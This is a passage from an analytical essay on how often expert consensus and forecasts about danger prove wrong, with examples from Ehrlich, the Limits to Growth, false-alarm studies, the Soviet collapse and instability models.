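The timing counts against the argument that Ehrlich's warning helped to prevent what it predicted, as the warning about CFCs did. Plant breeders had been developing the new wheat varieties in Mexico since the 1940s, and India imported 18,000 tonnes of the seed in 1966, two years before *The Population Bomb*. India's wheat harvest roughly doubled between the mid-1960s and the early 1970s. Older fears about population deserve some of the credit, because they had encouraged American foundations and governments to pay for this research, but Ehrlich's book came too late to share it. He also wrote in it that no crash programme could succeed.

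Lower birth rates could not have prevented famine in the 1970s either, because about four-fifths of the people alive in 1975 had already been born by 1968. Over a longer period they reduced the number of people to feed, and the book encouraged biologists to work on contraception. But roughly half of the fall in fertility in developing countries came from couples wanting fewer children, and the rest from couples becoming better able to have the number they wanted. Family planning programmes probably contributed more to the second change.

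With CFCs, governments also removed the cause of the harm. The world's population, by contrast, more than doubled after 1968, but the predicted mass starvation did not happen. The forecasters were roughly right about the growth but wrong about how farmers would respond to it.

The alarm also did harm. During India's state of emergency in the mid-1970s, officials sterilised more than six million men in a single year, many under threat of losing pay, housing or food rations. China limited most couples to one child from 1980. Neither government needed an American biologist's warnings to adopt its policy, but foreign experts and lenders had been pressing India for years to control its population.

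Ehrlich died on 13 March 2026, aged 93 (Stanford, *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died*, 2026), and the obituaries revived the argument about his work. Dorling, in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, credited him with alerting the public to environmental damage but wrote that his overemphasis on population had influenced oppressive policies. Kovarik (2026), in *Remembering Paul Ehrlich*, stressed his belief that scientists had a duty to speak out. Nater (2026), writing for Population Connection in *The response to Paul Ehrlich's death*, complained that most coverage focused on the controversy and neglected a highly respected scientist.

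The harshest criticism came in December, after the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a "visionary". Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, replied that he had envisioned using American helicopters and surgical instruments in a campaign of forced sterilisation in India. The title is an overstatement, since Ehrlich was right that population would keep growing and that people were damaging the natural world. But he remained eminent in biology through almost sixty years of failed predictions about famine, so the public can't have learned much from his eminence about how well he forecast.

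### The fear of too few people returns

Concern has now shifted back to falling populations. More than two-thirds of the world's people live in countries where fertility is below replacement. At 2023 rates, women in England and Wales would have an average of 1.4 children, according to the University of Southampton. Without migration, that would make each generation about a third smaller than the one before. The Centre for Social Justice's *"Death Day" marks new era as deaths set to overtake births* uses official projections to estimate that deaths began to outnumber births there in July 2026, with 588,000 deaths and 584,000 births over the following twelve months.

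The population of England and Wales is nevertheless about 62 million and is projected to keep rising. The University of Bath's *Fears about falling birthrate in England and Wales are misplaced* points out that fertility there has been below replacement since 1972 without the population shrinking. Immigration and longer lives have made up the difference, and the large baby-boom generations kept the number of parents high for decades.

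The United Nations' current projections, in *World Population Prospects 2024*, draw on 1,910 censuses (IISD). In the central projection, the world's population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly declines. Women now have about one child fewer on average than in 1990, according to Space Daily's *We often assume humanity will keep multiplying* (2026). In July 2026, Kurier's *Weltbevölkerung* presented the peak as a strain on the planet's capacity to support people, while other commentators worry about the decline that follows it.

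The UN improves on the forecasters of the 1930s by giving probabilities, such as an 80% chance that world population will peak before 2100. It also has better evidence, because fertility has now been low for half a century in countries with very different economies and cultures, whereas Charles had only a few years of data on fertility below replacement level. But the UN's central projection has also changed, and its 2024 figure for 2100 was about 700 million lower than its figure from a decade earlier, mainly because birth rates had fallen faster than it expected in some large countries.

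IIASA's *What will society look like after the world's population hits its peak?* (2026) describes new projections for 200 countries and territories that run to 2300. By then, population size will depend almost entirely on the birth rates of people not yet born.

Even the present birth rate is hard to interpret, because annual figures fall when women postpone having children, whether or not they eventually have fewer. British women born in the late 1960s and early 1970s had children later than their mothers' generation but eventually caught up, according to the Resolution Foundation. It will be about 15 years before anyone knows whether women born around 1990 have done the same.

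## How often is a consensus about danger wrong?

Nobody knows how often expert consensus about danger is wrong, because nobody has kept count. Famous cases don't show the rate either, since they are not a fair sample.

### Why famous cases give no error rate

Suppose experts have reached a consensus on each of 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 were real. They warned about 80 of the real dangers and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Years later, people remember half of the real dangers the experts missed, a third of the false alarms, an eighth of the correct warnings and none of the correct all-clears.

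| Outcome | All cases | Cases people remember |
|---|---|---|
| Hit | 80 | 10 |
| Miss | 20 | 10 |
| False alarm | 45 | 15 |
| Correct all-clear | 855 | 0 |
| Share of cases in which experts were wrong | 6.5% | 71% |

The same 35 famous cases would also fit a much worse record, so they can't show how often experts were wrong. If experts had reached a consensus on only 50 possible dangers, and people had since forgotten only 15 correct all-clears, the experts would have been wrong half the time.

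We could learn little about the experts' skill from even a complete list of their warnings unless we also knew how many of the dangers they considered were real. In the example, 36% of their warnings were false. If only 10 of the 1,000 dangers had been real, equally skilled experts would have given 8 correct warnings and about 50 false ones, so 86% of their warnings would have been false. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* gives this as the reason doctors don't screen everybody for rare diseases.

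### Counting false alarms

One way to avoid picking cases by their outcome is to use a list that someone else made. In 1977 Edward Lawless published a book about public controversies over technology. The sociologist Allan Mazur later checked 31 of its health warnings, dating from 1948 to 1971, against evidence from the following generation. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

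That makes 42% of the warnings false, although with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. Many of the warnings did not come from experts. Warnings from scientists doing ordinary research at established institutions were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners, so the scientists' false alarm ratio must have been below 42%. Heavily publicized warnings were no more or less likely to be true than others.

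Mazur's count includes no missed dangers, because Lawless listed only warnings that caused a public argument. A reviewer of Mazur in the magazine *Choice* noted that nobody had done a comparable study of ignored warnings that later proved true.

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious risks before the proof is complete, argue that it leads to needless regulation. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner published the best-known count of such cases in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They searched the literature and interviewed specialists, found 88 alleged false alarms, and accepted only four as real false alarms.

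Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, count a case as a false alarm only if regulators acted to reduce a suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the risk did not exist. They list all 88 cases, which divide as follows.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
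| Nobody regulated the supposed risk | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion and global warming are both among the 28 real risks, which shows how unreliable some of the accusations were.

All four accepted cases are American. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had extra maize planted because it expected a fungus, southern corn leaf blight, to ruin the harvest for a second year, but the fungus did much less damage. In 1977 the government decided to require warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. Regulators held back the use of radiation to kill germs in food, although repeated reviews have found the food safe to eat.

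In the fourth case, swine flu, the agreement among experts was unusually clear. In January 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and its emergence fitted three popular theories about how flu returns. President Gerald Ford called in the country's leading specialists, who voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had been vaccinated by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

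However, the specialists had agreed on a precaution, not on how likely an epidemic was. Many thought the vaccine was safe and that there was little to lose. If they were right, vaccination would make sense even if an epidemic was unlikely. Their more obvious mistake was giving too little thought to alternatives. One member of the government's vaccine committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed this.

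### What survives of "four in 88"

In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox objected that Hansen and colleagues had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, they had treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, ambiguous statistical links as proof of cause, and an assumption that children would swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared harm from dioxin, a toxic chemical, was real. He argued that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by these standards.

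Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. Their standard also makes false alarms hard to find, because scientists can rarely show that something is harmless. They mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic. An alarm over almost any other chemical could therefore remain "uncertain" indefinitely. For example, they class the 1959 scare over weedkiller on cranberries as uncertain, while Resources calls it a false alarm.

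Hansen and colleagues classified 64 of the 88 risks as real, uncertain or false. The share of those 64 that were false alarms depends heavily on the 32 uncertain ones. It is 6% if all of them are real and 56% if none are. If Cox is right about some of the "real" risks, the upper figure should be higher.

Hansen and colleagues showed that critics often call something a false alarm without good evidence, even though the critics had every reason to put their best examples forward. But "four in 88" is a share of accusations, and nobody counted the warnings that attracted no accusation. The study therefore can't support Hansen and Tickner's further claim that false alarms are rare compared with misses. The misses they have in mind, such as asbestos, come from a separate collection of cases that its editors chose to illustrate ignored warnings.

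Regulation is also a poor test of consensus, because governments sometimes act against expert opinion. Specialists broadly agreed that irradiated food was safe before regulators did, so the experts were right while the regulators were raising a false alarm. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism arose from a study of 12 children, and health agencies around the world kept recommending the vaccine. Although that case appears in a list of alleged false alarms, it should count as a success for expert consensus.

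### A consensus that never existed

Before asking whether a consensus was wrong, we have to check that it existed. Writers who doubt global warming often claim that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed that the world was about to cool. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) tested this claim by searching journal archives for papers from 1965 to 1979 relevant to the climate of the coming decades or century. They sorted the papers by whether they pointed to cooling, warming or neither, and counted how often other researchers had cited them by 1983.

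| What the papers pointed to | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling | 7 | 325 |
| Neither | 20 | 424 |
| Warming | 44 | 2,043 |

Most of these papers did not predict a temperature for a particular year. Peterson and colleagues counted a paper as pointing to warming if, for instance, it calculated the effect of doubling carbon dioxide, since scientists generally accepted that carbon dioxide was rising. They counted a paper on the cooling effect of dust and smoke as pointing to cooling for the same reason. The totals therefore reflect what researchers were working on as well as what they expected. But a group of 24 eminent climatologists surveyed in 1977 also tended to expect slight warming.

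There was no consensus on cooling at any point in the period, and the balance shifted further toward warming. Up to 1971 there were three cooling papers and six warming papers, so someone could reasonably have called the experts divided. From 1975 to 1979 there were two cooling papers and 31 warming papers.

The myth had some basis in fact. Average temperatures had fallen since the 1940s, the winters of 1972 and 1973 were severe in parts of Asia and North America, and in 1975 *Newsweek* ran a much-quoted story about a cooling world. The rest of it came from selective quotation. In 2003 James Schlesinger, a former US energy secretary, quoted a 1972 scientific report as saying that the present warm period should be drawing to an end. He left out its estimate that the next ice age was some 20,000 years away, and its statement that human activity might already have changed the climate's course.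 *The 1970s Global Cooling Zombie Myth* (Kirtley, 2018) was still answering attempts to revive the claim ten years after the count.

### How often do scientists overturn settled claims?

Philosophers have argued about the broader question of how often accepted science turns out to be false. Larry Laudan made the classic historical case for doubt in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* (1981). *How to be a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist* gives examples of theories that scientists once widely accepted, including that the Sun goes round the Earth, that heat is a fluid and that bad air causes disease. Many such theories made successful predictions before scientists abandoned them. The "pessimistic induction" is the inference from this record that today's successful theories will probably be abandoned too.

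Mizrahi objects that philosophers hand-picked the failed theories behind the pessimistic induction, which gives the argument the same weakness as a list of famous disasters. In a random sample of theories, Mizrahi found that scientists had abandoned about 15%, or 27% if theories still in dispute are included. Both figures are far below the majority that the argument needs, although they may be too low because recent theories have had little time to fail.

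Philosophers also disagree about what counts as overturning a theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* discusses whether scientists abandon theories whole or keep some parts. In the ozone case, scientists kept their account of how chlorine destroys ozone but repeatedly changed their estimate of the damage. Whether that was a success depends on whether someone was relying on the chemistry or the estimate.

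In *What is future-proof science?* (2022), the philosopher Peter Vickers argues that some scientific claims will never be overturned, and that outsiders can recognise them without studying the evidence. For a claim to qualify, the relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers states that no claim meeting these conditions has ever been overturned. Examples include the claims that smoking causes cancer and that continents drift. Satellites have since measured the drift directly.

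Nineteenth-century physicists were confident of several things that Einstein and others later showed to be false. Vickers, in *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, argues that this is not a counterexample to his conditions for a lasting claim, because those physicists were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries and so were not diverse enough. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, asks when a community is diverse enough. Vickers answers that he need not say, because his conditions are meant to be sufficient, not necessary, so he can set them as high as he likes.

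That answer is logically sound, but it makes the perfect record less impressive. If defenders can always say that a failed consensus was not diverse enough, failures will be hard to find. Large, international and diverse scientific communities are also fairly recent, so their claims have had less time to fail. Nobody has counted the claims that qualify. If 30 randomly chosen claims had all held up, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. If 1,000 had, the upper limit would be about 0.3%.

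### Do Vickers's conditions cover forecasts?

The conditions allow claims about the future. Astronomers would presumably call the date of the next solar eclipse a fact. But forecasts of slow catastrophes usually come with ranges and assumptions, which suggests that scientists do not regard them as settled.

Vickers's examples mostly concern the past or the present. In Durham University's *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he counts human-caused global warming as a known fact, but that does not settle how far the sea will rise by 2100. He also recommends wording claims loosely enough to survive new discoveries, so that "smoking causes cancer" stays true even if scientists revise their explanation of how it does so. A planner deciding how high to build a sea wall needs the details that such wording leaves out.

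Forecasts of human behaviour are even less likely to meet Vickers's conditions. In the interview *When is a Fact a Fact?*, Bacevic and Vickers discuss the social sciences, where Vickers thinks the strong agreement they require is rare. The demographers who expected depopulation were too small and too predominantly British a group to meet the conditions, and few economists in 2006 would have called the safety of the banks a scientific fact. In both cases, the conditions would not have given a planner false confidence, but they would not have given any guidance either. They are most useful for judging whether the mechanism behind a warning is real.

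### The record that would answer the question

To measure how often consensus about danger is wrong, researchers would have to choose statements without regard to what happened next. They could draw them at random from all the reports on future risks that national academies, health agencies and central banks published between, say, 1950 and 2000. The sample would have to include reassurances, which make up most of the missing cases. For each statement, they would record how many experts agreed, how likely they thought the harm was, and what they assumed governments would do.

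One team would then define what counts as the harm happening, without knowing whether it had. Another would look up the outcome and any precautions people had taken. The researchers would put cases that remained uncertain in a separate category and report the error rate twice, once counting all of them as real dangers and once counting none of them.

The sample would have to be large. If 6 out of 300 reassurances proved false, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9% to 4.3%, even if the cases were independent. Many would not be, since a single banking crisis can falsify dozens of reassuring reports.

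Researchers have done this in narrow fields. Hausfather and colleagues searched for every early climate projection that met their conditions, and An and colleagues scored growth forecasts for calm years as well as recessions. For new statements, Vickers and others have built a system for polling scientists. PhilPeople describes it as a pilot from 2022–23 covering a network of 30 academic institutions. If its organisers polled scientists about future dangers, they would have a dated record of agreement that nobody could select with hindsight, though they might wait decades to score it.

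## How have forecasts of societal collapse fared?

A few forecasts of societal collapse are old enough to check, but forecasters meant very different things by "collapse". In *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller, it meant sharp falls in food supplies, living standards and eventually population during the twenty-first century, according to the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021). Political scientists usually study smaller events. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) counts civil wars, genocides and "adverse regime changes". The regime changes include the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991, but also the end of France's Fourth Republic in 1958, which left France with a new constitution and a growing economy.

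Whether a forecast of collapse proves correct can depend on the definition of collapse. The end of the Soviet Union was not a collapse by the 1972 standard, since the world's population and food supply kept growing, but by the looser standard it was one of 141 episodes of instability in half a century.

### The Limits to Growth

The Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists, commissioned *The Limits to Growth* from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers built a computer model, World3, that links population, industrial capital, farming, non-renewable resources and pollution, and ran it from 1900 to 2100.

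*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) describes two feedback loops that make population and industry grow exponentially in the model. A larger population has more births 15 to 30 years later, and more investment builds more factories, whose output allows still more investment. According to *Towards a Cybernetic Foundation for Natural Resource Governance* (2018), limited farmland and minerals hold this growth back, and so does industrial pollution, which reduces harvests and therefore population.

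In the best-known scenario, the "standard run", industry must spend more and more of its capital on extracting scarce resources, until it can no longer replace worn-out machines. Industrial output falls, investment in farming falls with it, and the death rate rises. Population overshoots what the Earth can support because the limits act slowly. The large generations born in good years are still having children when food becomes scarce.

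More resources would not help much if growth continued. Suppose the world has enough of a metal to last 1,000 years at today's rate of use. If use grows by 3% a year, the metal runs out after about 116 years. Twice as much metal would last about 139 years, only 23 years longer. When the researchers doubled the resources in World3, the model still produced a collapse, but pollution caused it.

*The Limits to Growth* insisted that its scenarios were not predictions. But it also called a sudden decline in population and industry the "most probable" result if growth trends continued unchanged, which is a conditional forecast. In the standard run, industrial output begins to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience.

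In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus attacked this kind of modelling as "measurement without data". His target was World2, the engineer Jay Forrester's model and the predecessor of World3. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence and had left out technological progress and prices. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so people use less of it, recycle more and look for substitutes. The flat long-run prices of the five metals in Simon and Ehrlich's bet support this objection.

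Nebel and colleagues reply that many critics mistook one scenario for an exact prediction, and that overshoot and collapse recur under many different assumptions. But all the scenarios use the same equations, so this recurrence is weaker evidence than it seems. If the equations leave out how people respond to scarcity, that omission affects every scenario.

### Why a good fit proves little

Several researchers have compared World3's scenarios with what happened after 1972. Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, found in 2008 and again in 2012 that the standard run fitted best. Herrington's *Update to limits to growth* (2021) used newer data and a later version of the model, and found the closest matches were the scenario with double the resources and one in which technology solves most problems. Nebel and colleagues then found that the standard run fitted slightly better than the double-resources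 scenario, with an overall error of 0.33 to 0.35.

Resource depletion causes collapse in the first of these scenarios, and pollution causes it in the second. In the third, the population levels off and any collapse comes only at the end of the century. All three can fit the data because they differ little until the turning point, so a good fit so far does not show which ending is right.

Population growth between 1972 and 2020 was about as likely whether or not collapse was coming, so it is at most weak evidence for collapse. It is also evidence against forecasts that growth would stop before 2020.

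Nebel and colleagues also used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to better fit the past fifty years. This reduced the overall error by 18%, but some of the new values are strange. The delay before pollution does harm rose from 20 years to 116, and the share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. A model with this many adjustable parameters can match the past without describing what caused it.

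The adjusted model's curves turn down between 2024 and 2030. Nebel and colleagues warn against relying on this timing, and say the model's relationships hold only while the curves are rising, because a society in crisis would reorganise itself. But they saw possible early signs of decline, including a fall in a United Nations index of human development after 2019 and a rise in the world's death rate in 2020. The Covid-19 pandemic is a much simpler explanation, and both measures had recovered by 2023.

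World industrial output was still growing in 2025, and the United Nations expects population to grow until the 2080s. If neither has started to fall by the late 2030s, the standard run will have been wrong. Its good record so far covers only the years of growth before the predicted decline, which were easy to forecast.

### The scientists' warning of 1992

The closest case to a consensus of eminent thinkers about slow catastrophe is the 1992 *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. Its author was Henry Kendall, a physicist and Nobel laureate who chaired the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group. About 1,700 senior scientists signed it, including 104 Nobel laureates, most of the science laureates then alive. They warned that people and nature were "on a collision course" and that only a great change could avoid "vast human misery".

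This was more an elite consensus than an expert one, since Nobel Prizes go to physicists, chemists and medical researchers, and none is awarded for work on forests or fisheries. Signing was also a yes-or-no choice, so the signatures give little indication of how likely each signatory thought disaster was. Earlier that year, dozens of laureates had signed the Heidelberg Appeal, which warned against an irrational ideology opposed to scientific and industrial progress, and some people signed both documents.

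Twenty-five years later, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity: A Second Notice* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) checked the trends that Kendall had listed. This time 15,364 scientists signed.

| Trend | Change from 1992 to about 2016 |
|---|---|
| Emissions of gases that destroy ozone | −68.1% |
| Fresh water per person | −26.1% |
| Catch of sea fish | −6.4% |
| Number of ocean "dead zones" with very little oxygen | +75.3% |
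| Total area of forest | −2.8% |
| Abundance of wild vertebrates | −28.9% |
| Carbon dioxide emissions | +62.1% |
| Human population | +35.5% |

Ripple and colleagues concluded that only the ozone problem had improved enough, and that most of the other problems were getting far worse. Governments had agreed to restrict CFCs five years before the 1992 letter, so the letter wasn't the reason for that success.

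The list contains fewer separate pieces of evidence than it appears to, because the fall in fresh water per person largely reflects population growth. If the supply stays the same and population rises by 35.5%, water per person falls by 26.2%, almost exactly the figure in the table. The catch of sea fish is more informative, because Kendall had written that it was already at or above its sustainable limit, and it has since fallen even though fishing effort has increased.

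Most of these trends were well under way in 1992, so simply extending them would have produced the same predictions. Kendall's more ambitious claims have proved less accurate or cannot yet be judged. He quoted estimates that population would eventually reach between 12.4 and 14 billion, whereas the United Nations now expects a peak of about 10.3 billion. He also warned that a third of all species might be lost by 2100. In 2019 an international scientific panel on biodiversity estimated that about a million species, roughly one in eight, were threatened with extinction, which is consistent with very large losses but does not confirm his figure.

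The misery has not occurred on a global scale. The share of people in extreme poverty fell by more than half between 1992 and 2017, and Ripple and colleagues acknowledge progress against both poverty and hunger. The signatories can answer that people are living well by using up forests, fish and a stable climate, and that the harm will come later. This may be right, but they could give the same answer after any number of good decades.

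Kendall did give a deadline, warning that no more than "one or a few decades" remained before the chance to avert the threats would be lost. But nobody can observe whether that chance has been lost, and in 2017 Ripple and colleagues wrote that it would "soon" be too late, which implies that it was not too late yet. The signatories were broadly right about how people were damaging nature, but there is little evidence so far that they could predict the consequences for human welfare.

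The Union of Concerned Scientists now keeps the letter online with a note calling parts of it "deeply problematic", mainly because of its emphasis on population. This criticism is mostly moral, but the emphasis on population also led to the letter's clearest numerical error.

### The end of the Soviet Union

In 1985 the Soviet Union had the world's largest nuclear arsenal and a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, who promised reform. By the end of 1991 the country no longer existed. In October 1990, when most Soviet republics had already declared independence or sovereignty, the Christian Science Monitor's *The Perils of Russia-Watching* suggested that specialists of every school should be wearing dunce caps.

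Lipset and Bence (1994), in *Anticipations of the Failure of Communism*, examined why scholars failed to predict the Soviet collapse. Scholars on the right thought the Soviet state was too ruthless and well armed for anyone to overthrow it from within. Scholars on the left thought it was improving people's lives and had their support. Despite their other disagreements, both groups expected it to last. In 1987 virtually all Western specialists expected Gorbachev's reforms to stay within the communist system, and argued only about how far they would go.

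These political opponents were unlikely to share a bias, but they did share some premises, which made their agreement weaker evidence than it seemed. Both Marxist and non-Marxist scholars expected ethnic loyalties to fade as countries industrialised, but nationalism turned out to be the Soviet Union's greatest weakness. Many also accepted an estimate that the Soviet economy was about 60% as large as America's, which relied heavily on official Soviet data and was far too high.

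The people who did better had often looked at different evidence. In the 1970s and 1980s the American demographer Murray Feshbach used the Soviet Union's own health statistics to show that more babies were dying and adults were living shorter lives, which was happening in no other industrialised country. Some political scientists had also taken the possibility of collapse seriously, including six of the fourteen contributors to a 1969 book edited by Zbigniew Brzezinski, though they did not expect it soon. Lipset and Bence think this is about as much as anyone could reasonably ask. Specialists could have described a country in which a breakdown was possible, but they could not have known what Gorbachev would decide.

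Around 1970 the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik wrote an essay titled "Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?" He was right that the country was fragile, but he expected a war with China to destroy it.

American intelligence agencies had better information than the professors. *U.S. Intelligence Estimates of the Soviet Collapse* (Berkowitz 2008) quotes what the agencies' analysts told the government.

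| Date | What analysts wrote |
|---|---|
| July 1977 | Growth will slow and force hard choices on Soviet leaders |
| 1985 | The country's troubles will not threaten Kremlin rule or cause economic collapse |
| Spring 1989 | The stability of the system could be fundamentally threatened, perhaps by a coup |
| April 1991 | Explosive events are increasingly possible, including a coup by reactionary leaders |
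| 17 August 1991 | Hardliners may act before Gorbachev signs a new treaty on 20 August |

The coup began the day after the last warning. It failed within days, and the Soviet Union broke up four months later.

Berkowitz, a former CIA analyst, calls this record generally good and sometimes outstanding. Stansfield Turner, who ran the agency from 1977 to 1981, wrote that its official view had "missed by a mile". He said he had never heard a suggestion of systemic economic trouble, but the 1977 report makes that hard to accept. Berkowitz, though, is too generous about the 1985 estimate. He points out that such estimates normally looked five years ahead and that the collapse came just afterwards, but the estimate was still wrong because the analysts had extended their reassurance to "the foreseeable future".

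The 1989 warning was useful and came more than two years early, but it described a possibility without giving its probability. Nobody can therefore calculate a Brier score for it, and readers could decide for themselves how seriously to take it. Berkowitz and Richelson argue in *The CIA Vindicated* that the agency did predict the collapse. A fairer summary is that its analysts recognised the decline early but were slow to recognise the danger.

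The timing of the collapse may have been impossible to predict. Under a dictatorship, people hide their opposition, and many will protest only if enough others do. Suppose the first of ten citizens will protest alone, the second will join one other person, the third will join two, and so on. All ten end up in the street. If the second citizen needs two companions instead of one, the first protests alone. The two groups are almost identical, and even a poll that everyone answered honestly would barely distinguish them. A specialist can therefore know that discontent is widespread without knowing whether the regime will last a month or twenty years.

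### Turchin's forecast for the 2010s

Statistical models might avoid some of these problems, because they do not depend on guessing what a particular leader will do. In 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to history, predicted in the journal *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the next decade.

Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, explain the method. They calculate a Political Stress Indicator by multiplying three measures:

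- Popular distress, which rises when wages fall behind the economy and more people are young and live in cities.
- Competition within the elite, which rises when there are more rich and ambitious people than good positions for them.
- Weakness of the state, which rises with government debt and public distrust.

Because the measures multiply, modest changes add up quickly. If each rises by 26%, the indicator doubles.

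To test the forecast, Turchin and Korotayev counted anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots involving more than 100. Both became roughly ten times as frequent in the United States and the United Kingdom after 2010. Their data ended in 2018, before the large American protests over the killing of George Floyd in 2020 and the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021.

The forecast was right about the direction of unrest, even though unrest had been falling for decades and extending that trend would have given the wrong answer. Because the forecast included a turning point that has since come, its success shows more than the *Limits to Growth* comparisons can.

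It is less clear how much credit the theory deserves. The forecast gave no probability and did not specify how to measure instability or how large a rise would count. The forecaster helped choose the measures ten years later. The starting level was also very low, which made a tenfold increase easier to reach. Most of the American events after 2010 were peaceful demonstrations, which outnumbered riots five to one, and a country with many peaceful protests is not necessarily close to breaking down.

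France, Italy and Spain had very similar increases in unrest, although Turchin and Korotayev had full models only for the United States and the United Kingdom. They treat this similarity as further support, but it could equally mean that something common to all five countries, such as the 2008 financial crisis or the spread of social media, caused the unrest. A better test would calculate the indicator for thirty countries in advance and check whether those with the highest scores had the most unrest.

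Turchin has pointed to a separate pattern of American turmoil roughly every fifty years, around 1870, 1920 and 1970, as Time reported in 2020. Three peaks are very few to establish a cycle from, and the peak expected around 1820 did not occur.

### An accurate model with mostly false alarms

The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force tested its model on many countries at once. Goldstone and colleagues needed only four pieces of information to forecast instability two years ahead: the type of government, infant mortality, whether at least four neighbouring countries had armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. The type of government mattered most. Other things being equal, partial democracies with bitterly opposed factions had more than thirty times the odds of instability of full autocracies.

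They then simulated making forecasts from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data for each one. They counted a warning for each country in the riskiest fifth that year. Each case in the table is one country in one year.

| | Instability began | Country stayed stable |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 18 | 233 |
| No warning | 3 | 992 |

The model identified 86% of the crises and 81% of the calm cases, but only 18 of its 251 warnings, or 7%, came true. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, someone who always predicted calm would have been right more often than the model, in 98% of cases.

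Even a reasonably accurate test for a rare event can produce mostly false warnings. Suppose crises begin in 2% of cases, and a model gives a warning before 80% of crises (its sensitivity) and no warning in 80% of calm cases (its specificity). In 10,000 cases there are 200 crises, and the model gives warnings before 160 of them. It also gives 1,960 false warnings, a fifth of the 9,800 calm cases. Only 160 of 2,120 warnings, about 8%, are followed by a crisis. For half of the warnings to come true, the model would have to be right about more than 98% of the calm cases.

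The warnings are still useful. In the test by Goldstone and colleagues, instability followed 7% of warnings but only 0.3% of forecasts of stability, so it was about 24 times as likely after a warning. A 7% chance may be enough to justify a minor precaution, such as watching a country more closely, but it is probably too low to justify evacuating an embassy or cancelling every investment.

Some false alarms were also early warnings of instability that took more than two years to develop. Goldstone and colleagues estimated that almost half of the countries entering the riskiest tenth would become unstable within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. However, they made these longer-range estimates using data they had also used to build the model.

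The Soviet Union shows a limit of the method. The model treats one-party dictatorships as the safest type of government, so in the mid-1980s the country's political system would have lowered its predicted risk. The reforms that weakened the system would probably have moved the country into a riskier category, but only once they were under way.

In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) found that the model's accuracy had varied widely over time. It peaked in the decade that Goldstone and colleagues used for their test, began to fall around 2005, and was relatively poor in more recent years. The Arab uprisings of 2011 explained only part of the decline. Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in models of armed conflict and peaceful uprisings, and concluded that the causes of instability change over time.

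## What does disagreement among experts say about a forecast?

The spread of experts' best guesses is not a safe guide to how much they know, because it leaves out how unsure each expert is. People often use it to judge forecasts of collapse anyway, since such forecasts are hard to score. They take widely differing answers as a sign that nobody knows and similar answers as a sign that the experts do.

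### Two kinds of uncertainty

Suppose a port asks ten specialists how far the sea will rise there by 2100. Their best guesses average 60 centimetres, with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of only 5 centimetres. But each specialist is very unsure of their own guess and puts a standard deviation of 30 centimetres around it.

The port can pool the ten forecasts by giving each equal weight. The variance of the result, which is its standard deviation squared, has two parts:

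total variance = average variance of the individual forecasts + variance of the individual means

The pooled forecast's variance here is 900 + 25 = 925, so its standard deviation is about 30 centimetres. Disagreement accounts for less than 3% of that variance. If the distributions are bell-shaped, the pooled forecast gives a 9% chance of a rise of more than a metre, which a planner who saw only the best guesses would think practically impossible.

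Another panel could have the same total uncertainty if its experts' best guesses had a standard deviation of 30 centimetres and each expert's own uncertainty was only 5 centimetres. Newspapers would call that panel deeply divided, but its pooled forecast would be no less certain.

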